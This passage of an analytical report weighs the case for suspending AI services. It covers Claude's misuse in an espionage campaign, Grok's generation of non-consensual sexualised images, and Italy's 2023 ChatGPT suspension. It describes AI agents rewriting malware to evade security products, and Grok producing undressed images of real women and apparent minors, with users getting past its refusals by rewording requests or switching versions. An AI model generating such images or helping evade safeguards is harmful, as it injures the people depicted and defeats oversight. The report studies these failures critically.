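Graham made the good point that Anthropic could detect the group only because it was using Anthropic's systems, which favours keeping attackers on a hosted service. If the group had run a model on its own computers, no provider would have seen the attack or been able to warn anyone. This supports monitoring a running service for misuse, but not letting known attackers continue, and Anthropic did not let them.

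By September 2026, Anthropic had found the campaign's method in use among every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Bans had ended one group's known access but had not stopped the method from spreading. Anthropic was not the only source of the problem, however. By then anyone could download free software that organises AI agents into a similar attack, and a short suspension of Claude in 2025 would not have prevented that.

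### How providers responded to later campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking and influence operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published the following month, describes two more influence cases. Some of these campaigns were larger or lasted longer than the 2025 campaign.

| Campaign | Known reach | What made it hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
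| Russian espionage (Anthropic) | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | AI agents rewrote malicious software after security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group (Anthropic) | One breach exposed data from about 200 organisations | Attackers used one stolen customer key for about three weeks |
| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys |
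| Russian influence in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | Anthropic first identified it through a tip from outside researchers |
| Russian influence in Latin America (OpenAI) | False claims that prompted fact-checks and official denials | Operators used VPNs to get round a country block |
| Iranian influence (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications | Operators used VPNs and seven fake journalists |

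The stolen keys are a particular problem for a strategy based on bans. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model. When an attacker steals one, the misuse appears under an innocent customer's name, and cancelling the key can break that customer's product. Checking new accounts does not help, because the attacker never opens one.

The influence campaigns show why a campaign's reach is a poor measure of how much a suspension would achieve. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, but much of what they published was original research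 by local employees. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

Taking ChatGPT offline would therefore have made the operation less convenient to run and prevented a few forgeries, but its front organisation would have carried on. OpenAI already refused access from Russia, and the operators had used VPNs to get around the restriction. They could also have switched to other tools. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

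Both companies cut off the access they had found in these campaigns and shared information with the authorities. No provider appears to have suspended a whole service over an espionage or influence campaign. As far as the published cases show, the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is not an exception, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026.

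### What would have justified a suspension

Anthropic could have suspended Claude only after detecting the campaign, which had by then run for up to 14 days. The investigation took another ten days, so even an immediate suspension would have covered only the last ten of about 24 days. Because Anthropic was already banning accounts during those ten days, a suspension would have stopped only the misuse on accounts it had not yet found. It would also have cut off millions of people from Claude for up to ten days.

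On the published evidence, a full suspension would have done more harm than good. It could have been justified if the bans were failing, for example because the attackers were opening new accounts faster than Anthropic could find them and were still breaking into new organisations. Even then, Anthropic should first have considered pausing Claude Code for new customers or capping how fast it could work. Either would have inconvenienced many honest programmers, but far fewer people than a full suspension.

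The likely harm would also have mattered. Anthropic reported data theft, which can be very damaging, especially when the data belongs to a government. Evidence that the attackers were about to take control of equipment at a chemical plant would have justified much more disruption, because people could have died. It would then have been reasonable to suspend the service before investigators were sure, and restore it once they had closed the attackers' route in.

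Anthropic would also have needed reason to think the attackers could not easily manage without Claude. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. A state can probably find ten hackers, so losing Claude would have slowed this group down without stopping it. The lone hacktivist of 2026 had no team to replace Claude. A suspension might have ended that campaign, but cancelling the stolen keys would have ended it with far less disruption to everyone else.

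In its report, Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned, whether the attackers returned, or how many break-ins happened after it detected the campaign. Those details would make its decision easier to judge. For instance, if most of the break-ins happened during the ten-day investigation, a brief suspension would look more reasonable.

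## Grok's sexualised images: partial limits, national blocks and a court order

The people who misused Grok did so in public, and they far outnumbered the spies who misused Claude while hidden among millions of ordinary customers. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and people can use it on its own website and phone app or through X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025 it became common for X users to ask Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Over the next three months, xAI limited the function in stages, three Asian governments blocked Grok, and a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop.

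### From launch to outcry

People had been using Grok to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie since at least May 2025. Around 29 December, Musk announced a feature that made this much easier by letting X users have Grok edit images other people had posted, without having to ask the person pictured. Some users wanted sexual poses, and others wanted blood and bruises.

On 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok create images of women in bikinis. French ministers reported Grok's sexualised images to prosecutors the same day. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said users had made sexualised images of her, including one from a photograph of her as a child. She sued xAI on 15 January.

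xAI seems to have been badly prepared. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X also has to assess its own risks under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

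### What each limit left open

xAI's lawyers say the company tightened its filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January. The next limit, on 9 January, concerned payment. The @grok account on X stopped posting images for people who did not subscribe. Everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button, the Grok website and the app, as The Verge pointed out that day, and subscribers could carry on as before. The change probably made the trend less visible, and a payment gives X some idea of who is asking. But it does not help a woman that the man undressing her picture has a subscription.

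On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. The limit applied to subscribers too, but only on that account. Two days later The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had been able to post such videos on X without any sign of moderation. On 26 January CBS News reported that X and the separate Grok app still let users digitally undress people without their consent.

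xAI's lawyers said the company had already added stricter safeguards worldwide on 20 January. These covered the @grok account, the Grok tab inside X and the website. The lawyers did not mention the phone app.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, tested Grok on 9 March by using it to make a sexualised video of a real man from a photograph. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. In a letter to the companies two days later, Offlimits said it was still easy to make illegal images with a free or paid account.

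By 19 March, xAI had restricted Imagine, its image and video generator, to paying subscribers on the website and app, although Offlimits had said in its letter of 11 March that paid accounts could make illegal images too. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also covers that investigation.

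xAI could have avoided much of this by applying one rule to every version of Grok from the start. Instead, it restricted one account, then the website, then free users, and anyone who met a refusal could try another version. Someone who is refused by a different company's model at least has to find a new tool. Here the next tool belonged to the same company and was sometimes one click away.

### How many images Grok made

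Researchers and journalists measured the misuse in several ways, nearly all of them in the first two weeks.

| Who measured | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit | 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| AI Forensics, for a Wired article of 7 January | About 800 recovered items from Grok's website and app | Almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity |
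| A separate analysis reported by Bloomberg | Grok's images over 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit | 20,000 images from an estimated 4.6 million posted between 29 December and 8 January | 65% were sexualised, and 0.5% appeared to show minors in a sexualised way |

The first AI Forensics study is good evidence that Grok was producing images of young people, but most of the images in the 2% were not necessarily sexual. Thirty images in that group, or 0.15% of the sample, showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The study also covers only the first few days of the new feature.

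The second study found much worse material, in places outside X that the public could not easily see. The researchers examined only items that somebody had managed to recover, which may be very different from the rest, so their results don't show how common such material was. The proportion showing child abuse, almost a tenth, therefore cannot be applied to everything on Grok's website.

The 24-hour count shows most clearly how fast Grok was making sexualised images. The rate was 6,700 an hour, or about 160,000 a day. According to the same analysis, this was 84 times the combined output of the five leading deepfake websites, which implies that those sites together made about 80 an hour. However, the count covered only one day, when the trend was getting a lot of attention.

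CCDH tried to cover the whole period. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) explains its method. CCDH judged 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images to be sexualised, and 101 of them to show likely minors. It then scaled these numbers up to all the images Grok had posted on X. For minors, the sum is roughly

4,600,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000

The same calculation for all sexualised images gives about 3 million, an average of around 11,000 an hour, compared with 6,700 an hour in the 24-hour count. The two analyses may have defined a sexualised image differently, or the rate may have changed from day to day.

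The figure of 23,000 is uncertain because it depends on only 101 images. If the sample was random, chance alone would give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could cause a larger error, since nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. Applying AI Forensics' figure of 0.15% to the same 4.6 million images would give only about 7,000, but AI Forensics used different dates and definitions.

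Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's number is an estimate of images that appear to show children, some of which might not meet a legal definition of abuse material. However, CCDH counted only images posted to X, so the total would be higher with those from the website and app.

These studies also can't show how many people Grok's users harmed, because one woman might appear in fifty images, while other images might show invented people or adults who had asked for the edit. Nobody has published a comparable count for the months after xAI's January limits. The later tests prove that people could still make the images, but they didn't measure how many Grok was producing.

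### Blocks in three countries

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Length | What came before access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | X wrote to the ministry about steps to prevent misuse |
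| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | X announced additional safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | xAI promised to remove specific tools because of concerns about child safety |

The blocks probably put some pressure on xAI, but it is hard to say how much. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, the day X announced its limit on revealing clothing. The stricter worldwide safeguards came on 20 January, just before the Philippines and Malaysia restored access, but xAI might have added them without any block.

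The three governments got mostly a promise in return for restoring access. xAI said its 20 January safeguards applied globally, but Offlimits got past them in March. Unless xAI had taken extra measures in these countries, people there could probably have made the same video. The governments would have had better grounds for restoring access if they had first asked independent testers to try the website, the app and X.

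A national block protects people only from users in the same country. A block in Indonesia stops users there from reaching Grok, unless they use a VPN, but it doesn't stop someone in Texas from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph. She benefits only if the people who would have targeted her also live in Indonesia. That may often be true when the culprit is a classmate or a former boyfriend, but less often when the victim is famous.

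### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, acting in victims' interests, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February. It received no reply at first and applied for an urgent court order on 19 February, which the judge granted 35 days later. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls it the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexualised images made without consent.

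In its judgment of 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) made slightly different orders against three companies:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also may not produce, offer or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- X's Irish company, which runs X in Europe, may not offer Grok on X for as long as Grok breaches either ban.
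- X Corp, the American company that runs X elsewhere, may not offer Grok on X for as long as Grok breaches the ban on undressing people.

Each company must pay Offlimits 100,000 euros for every day, or part of a day, on which it fails to comply, up to 10 million euros per company and 30 million for all three. A company would reach its limit after 100 days, and the daily penalty would then give it no further reason to comply. Offlimits could presumably go back to court for a higher penalty.

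The companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. According to Jahangir, they had ten working days to do so after Offlimits formally served the judgment on them.

Offlimits only had to show the judge reasonable doubt about whether xAI's safeguards worked, and xAI could not remove that doubt. Its lawyers said that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They reported that Grok refused when they repeated Offlimits' requests in the Grok tab on X, but this test did not cover the website or the app. They also admitted that they had not tried requests that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal.

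That last excuse is partly reasonable. A company should not break the law to test its product, which makes filters against child abuse material unusually hard to check. But a company that has not tested its filters should not claim to know whether they work.

The judge mistakenly treated xAI's categorical denial as written on 9 March, the day Offlimits made its video, although the judgment's own summary of the facts dates the letter to 6 March. The error hardly matters, because the denial was wrong about what Grok could do three days later, and the companies repeated it at the hearing on 12 March.

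xAI also argued that users generate the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The court replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. This seems correct. A user can break the law with Grok and still leave xAI as the only party able to stop the next thousand users.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. If xAI can't tell whether someone in a photograph lives in the Netherlands, it can obey only by refusing to undress anybody. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for Offlimits, told Jahangir that Grok and X would have to stop offering the function "not only in the Netherlands".

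The court protected only people who live in the Netherlands, reasoning that they suffer the harm there even if someone makes or shares the picture abroad. It decided it had no power over X Corp's distribution outside the country of images of invented children, so X Corp's ban is narrower. The worldwide effect is therefore a practical consequence of how Grok works, and xAI could in theory avoid it by checking consent or residence. It is hard to see how xAI would do that, because the person who uploads a photograph is usually not the person in it.

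It is also unclear how well Grok's safeguards must work for the companies to avoid penalties. The court wrote that they would owe nothing if they made it impossible to generate the unlawful images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, says the ban on offering Grok on X lasts as long as anyone can exploit Grok to make illicit content. No filter is likely to meet that standard, but removing the ability to edit photographs of people would come much closer.

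The ruling is provisional, and a full trial could end differently. Journalists have not reported an appeal or said whether Offlimits has collected any penalties. Wired's June findings do not show whether xAI broke the order, because the famous women in the deepfakes may not live in the Netherlands.

### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months, according to the 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding against X. It had decided to focus on whether X protects people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. After X fixed a fault in its age checks that had no direct connection with the Grok reports, Ofcom set aside the question of whether X protects children from legal pornography. It planned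 another update before the end of the year.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it in Britain. The court may do so only if the order is proportionate and would prevent significant harm.

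These powers are strong but poorly suited to this problem. Ofcom is investigating X, so a block would cut people off from the whole social network. The investigation does not cover the separate Grok website and app, where Wired found the most graphic material.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the case was still undecided. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has not yet enforced the old ones, and argues that if it cannot act over child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design.

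The criticism is fair, but a specific ban may be quicker to enforce. The Commission must examine how X assessed its risks and whether Grok counts as part of X to prove a breach of the Digital Services Act. A regulator enforcing a ban on nudification tools could start by examining what the tool does.

Some other authorities have moved faster. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. In Ireland, police investigations rose from 200 in mid-January to 244 by 3 March, and about half concerned child sexual abuse material. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. In the United States, xAI failed to overturn Minnesota's ban on AI-made fake nudes, according to Drimble's *Rechter VS handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden ondanks verzet Musk* (2026).

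In June, people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes. This misuse has probably fallen a lot since early January, because the public @grok account no longer makes them for anyone who asks, but without a new count this is a guess.

### Should xAI have switched image editing off?

The case for suspension in the first days of January is very strong, and most of the reasons that favoured keeping Claude running in 2025 do not apply. Anthropic needed ten days to work out how far the espionage campaign went, while xAI could see the misuse by reading its chatbot's public replies. Anthropic could also ban a limited group of accounts, whereas thousands of unconnected people were misusing Grok, and others could join in as soon as they saw somebody else's picture.

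Switching off image editing would also have done users little harm. The feature was only a few days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. Users would have lost some harmless edits and jokes, and could have used another photo editor. Grok could still have answered questions and written code. About two thirds of the images in CCDH's sample were sexualised. Even if many of those were lawful, Grok's situation was very different from that of a service where a tiny fraction of users cause harm.

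Waiting did much more harm. If xAI had switched the function off everywhere at the end of 2 January, after the Reuters count, it would have prevented about 1 million sexualised images by the end of 8 January at the rate in the 24-hour count, or 1.6 million at CCDH's average rate. These figures are rough because the rate changed and not every image harmed someone. But once strangers have copied a picture, the victim cannot get it back, so fixing the filters later does not help her.

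Some users would have moved to other tools, but it seems unlikely that most of them would have gone looking for one. The deepfake websites already existed, and together they were making only about 80 images an hour. Many Grok users were probably joining in with a public joke, which they could do without leaving X or paying. The objection that users would move elsewhere is therefore weaker here than it was for a state espionage group with a mission and a budget.

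X mainly blamed the users. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including a permanent ban. xAI later sued one user, a 67-year-old man in South Carolina. According to PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*, xAI alleges that he used two accounts to make sexual deepfakes of real people and uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors. xAI says Grok refused several times and he reworded his requests.

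Punishing such users is reasonable and may deter others, but it is no substitute for fixing the product. By xAI's account, the man was active from 8 December to 18 February, so he was still trying four weeks after the stricter safeguards began. One lawsuit in July also does very little about the 6,700 images generated every hour in January.

Musk questioned whether the worst harm had happened, saying on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. The statement may have been sincere, but it did not cover adults, or the images of children in bikinis or transparent clothes that AI Forensics had already found. Wired had also reported a week earlier on graphic images of people who looked very young. Even if Musk doubted that report, it was a good reason to switch the function off while xAI checked.

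A better reply is that no image generator is perfect, so requiring perfection would shut them all down. This is true, and it is a problem with the strictest reading of the Amsterdam order. But in early January, Grok was failing more than occasionally. xAI could have removed the function, repaired it, and restored it once outside testers using free and paid accounts could rarely get past the safeguards on any version.

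In early February, J.B. Branch of the American consumer group Public Citizen and other campaigners published an open letter urging the US government to stop using Grok in federal agencies. These included the Department of Defense, which planned to run Grok on its own networks. Branch argued that agencies should not trust sensitive data to a model with such a poor safety record. The letter also cited earlier failures, including antisemitic posts.

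Suspending federal use of Grok would not have protected the women in the pictures, because federal employees were not making them, though it might have put financial pressure on xAI. The direct argument for suspension depends on whether the failures reveal something about Grok that matters in government work. The images alone are weak evidence that Grok would leak a document or summarise it badly. They are better evidence about xAI, which released a risky feature with hardly any safety staff and then made claims about its safeguards that did not hold up. An agency could reasonably pause its use of Grok until it had done its own tests, and the disruption would be small if it already had another supplier.

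Blocking a whole service across a country is harder to defend. When Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had not ruled out any option, including a ban on X, Musk accused the government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government was not considering a ban.

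Musk's objection has some force against a ban on X, where millions of people follow the news and argue about politics. A government that can close a social network over one feature could be tempted to use the same power against its critics. The objection is much weaker against a block on Grok alone. It is weaker still against an order to remove only the function that undresses strangers in photographs, because nobody needs that function to criticise the government.

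The three Asian governments blocked Grok nationally, so users there lost a general chatbot for up to 22 days because of its image tools. A block may have been the only measure the governments could impose quickly on a foreign company that had left open most ways to make the sexualised images. xAI could have made the blocks unnecessary by turning off image editing itself.

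## Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT and its measured costs

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and to the lack of age checks. Although the suspension was not a response to misuse, it is useful for judging suspensions that are, because neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT and researchers could estimate the suspension's effects by comparing Italy with them.

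### The order and the conditions for return

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. Liguori and Foco (2023) list four grounds for the order in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

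The order restricted the use of data and did not directly require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off. But a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy starting on 31 March. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

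OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April to get the suspension lifted. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice and show it to Italian users. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training and have false information about them corrected or erased. It also had to change the legal basis it gave for training on users' data, and ask users in Italy for their age. The other two measures, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, had deadlines in May.

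OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). OpenAI let users across Europe opt out of having their chats used for training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

These conditions were much more specific than those for Grok's return in 2026, which were mostly promises. But the authority probably did not need to suspend ChatGPT to get them. Most of the measures were notices and forms, which it could have ordered with a deadline while the service kept running. Protecting children was a more urgent reason for the suspension, but the age check that OpenAI had to add before returning relied on the age users typed in, so a ten-year-old could get in by entering a false one.

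The suspension gave OpenAI a strong reason to act quickly. The authority later accused the company of failing to carry out the information campaign, one of the two measures it was allowed to complete after access returned. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

### What happened to the fine

In December 2024 the authority announced a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI. It had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The decision also covered the missing age checks and OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 breach to the authority.

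A Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the authority no longer had the power to make it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian authority opened its case for penalties. The authority argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before then. The court disagreed and held that the authority should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

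The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, a point that PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) also stresses. It also did not annul the 2023 suspension. It noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take urgent temporary measures even when another country's regulator is in charge, but found that this exception did not cover the fine. An authority may therefore be able to suspend a service quickly but unable to punish the company afterwards, as happened here when Italian users lost ChatGPT for four weeks and OpenAI ended up with no fine.

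The authority has used the same kind of order since. In 2025, it limited the use of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

### Why a sudden block works as an experiment

It is hard to measure ChatGPT's value by comparing users with non-users, because users may be more productive for other reasons, such as being keener on new tools. The Italian suspension cut off users regardless of how productive they were. It came without warning, so businesses could not prepare, and the authority's reasons had nothing to do with Italian companies' performance.

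Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in Italy and subtract the change in similar countries over the same days:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of developers who write code on a given day falls from 24% to 21% in Italy, and from 24% to 23% in France. The estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, because Italy's share would probably have fallen by 1 point anyway.

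Comparing Italy with other countries isolates the effect of the suspension only if Italy would otherwise have changed in the same way they did. A strike or local holiday in Italy that week could be mistaken for an effect of the suspension. Easter fell nine days after the suspension began, so researchers had to be careful about which days they compared.

Evasion is another source of error. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers during the suspension, points out that people who kept using ChatGPT dilute the measured effect. If *u* is the share of developers who relied on ChatGPT, *e* is the share of those who got round the block and *d* is the effect on somebody who really lost access, then the average effect is

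*u*(1 − *e*)*d*

If 30% of developers relied on ChatGPT and a third of them got around the block, 20% would have lost access, and the average effect across all developers would be a fifth of the effect on those who lost it. This assumes that the block did not affect developers who got around it, but they would also have lost something if doing so took time.

### Software developers: a 50% fall that mostly disappeared

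David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, studied developers' public activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They finished a first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the suspension was still in force. It reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50%. In June 2024 they replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a very different conclusion.

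| | April 2023 draft | June 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,200, of whom 1,786 were in Italy | More than 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Period after the block | First two working days, then the next three | First four working days |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a software release that day | Whether a developer did any of several kinds of productive work that day |
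| Result | Releases fell by about half for two days, then recovered | No significant overall change in output |

The 50% figure covers only software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. A release is a finished version of a program that other people can download, and developers publish one only rarely. For this group, the chance of a release on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The margin of error is wide, allowing a fall of roughly 10% to 90%. The draft's broader measures of coding activity showed no significant fall, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change at all.

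The 2024 paper is better evidence because it covers more people and more kinds of work. Its margin of error rules out an average fall of more than about 4% in the chance that a developer produced something on a given day. But if only a fifth of developers had lost a tool they relied on, a 4% average fall would mean a 20% fall for them.

Italian developers did become less likely to close "issues", which are reports of bugs or other tasks to finish. Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, and a few will look significant by luck. The result became weaker once they corrected for this.

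Less experienced developers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 8%, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on answers they could not tell were wrong, and cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

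After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that beginners' work improved in quality was stronger than the evidence that it increased in quantity. However, the paper counts anyone whose GitHub account dates from 2017 or later as less experienced, and some of them were probably veterans with new accounts. Public code also leaves out much of what companies do privately. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that researchers using such natural experiments see people in real jobs but often lack detailed data on individual tasks, so it is hard to tell why output changed.

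### How people got round the block

OpenAI blocked connections that appeared to come from Italy, so users could get past the block with a VPN. On the first working day after the block, Italian searches for VPNs jumped by 52 points on Google's scale of relative interest, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Over the working week, they rose by an average of about 21 points. *Beyond Code* also found a jump, and searches returned to their earlier level after the suspension ended.

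People who search for a VPN may not use one, so the economists also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by nearly 10% over the week. This supports the idea that some people evaded the block, but neither the VPN searches nor the Tor data show how many reached ChatGPT.

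Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work computers, so an office worker could lose ChatGPT while someone at home used these tools to get it back in a few minutes. Such easy evasion is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop misuse, because a determined criminal has more reason to evade a block than an ordinary user does.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, examined how investors expected the loss of ChatGPT to affect Italian companies. They estimated how many of the tasks in each company's line of work ChatGPT could do or help with, then compared Italian companies with listed European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. During the suspension, shares in the Italian companies more exposed by this measure did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller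 and newer companies did especially badly.

The researchers also tested whether these companies react more to any bad news about Italy. They did not find the same pattern in August 2022, when the credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country.

Even so, 9% is far too large to be the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. A company whose yearly profit is 10% of its market value would lose less than 0.8% of that value if it made no profit for 28 days. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. That fear would also explain why the prices of exposed companies had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, though other differences between the companies could have contributed.

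The 9% is also a difference between two groups of companies, not a loss to the whole country. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market. They suggest large companies may have gained because the suspension held back smaller rivals, but warn that the effect on a whole market is hard to measure.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the team's paper, published in an accounting journal. Its abstract focuses on financial analysts and does not mention the 9%. Analysts in Italy published fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, which made trading more expensive.

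The comparison of analysts is more convincing than the share-price result because both groups followed the same company and saw the same news about it. The researchers also used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts relied on AI less during the suspension, so the block reduced use in at least one profession despite the VPNs.

### What outages add

Researchers can also measure dependence on ChatGPT by studying its technical failures. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock market hours. It compares individual investors' trading in each five-minute period with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

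Studying outages has two advantages over studying the Italian case. There were 21 outages, so a single unusual week matters less, and people cannot use a VPN to reach a service that is down everywhere. But the outages may not be random. If big news sent so many people to ChatGPT that it crashed, the news itself could also change how they traded.

SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes another outage study, which could not determine whether investors had used ChatGPT to choose trades, to analyse information or for something unrelated. Changes in trading are also a poor measure of loss, since an investor who makes fewer impulsive trades may end up richer. Researchers often study stock markets because they record every trade to a fraction of a second. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of the losses an AI outage causes a hospital, a school or a small business.

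### What the Italian results mean now

A suspension today could do more harm than Italy's did in 2023, when the effect on developers was small. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy suspended it, and few companies had had time to build it into their work. *ChatGPT di OpenAI raggiunge 1 miliardo di utenti, prezzi tagliati* (Pulcini, 2026) reports that it passed one billion users in July 2026. Developers also rely on AI much more now. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites an estimate that by the end of 2024 AI had helped write about 30% of the functions (small units of a program) that US developers contributed.

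The finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT is probably out of date. It depended on a chatbot that often got programming questions wrong, and current models are far better at writing code. Losing access to one now would more likely reduce what a beginner can do.

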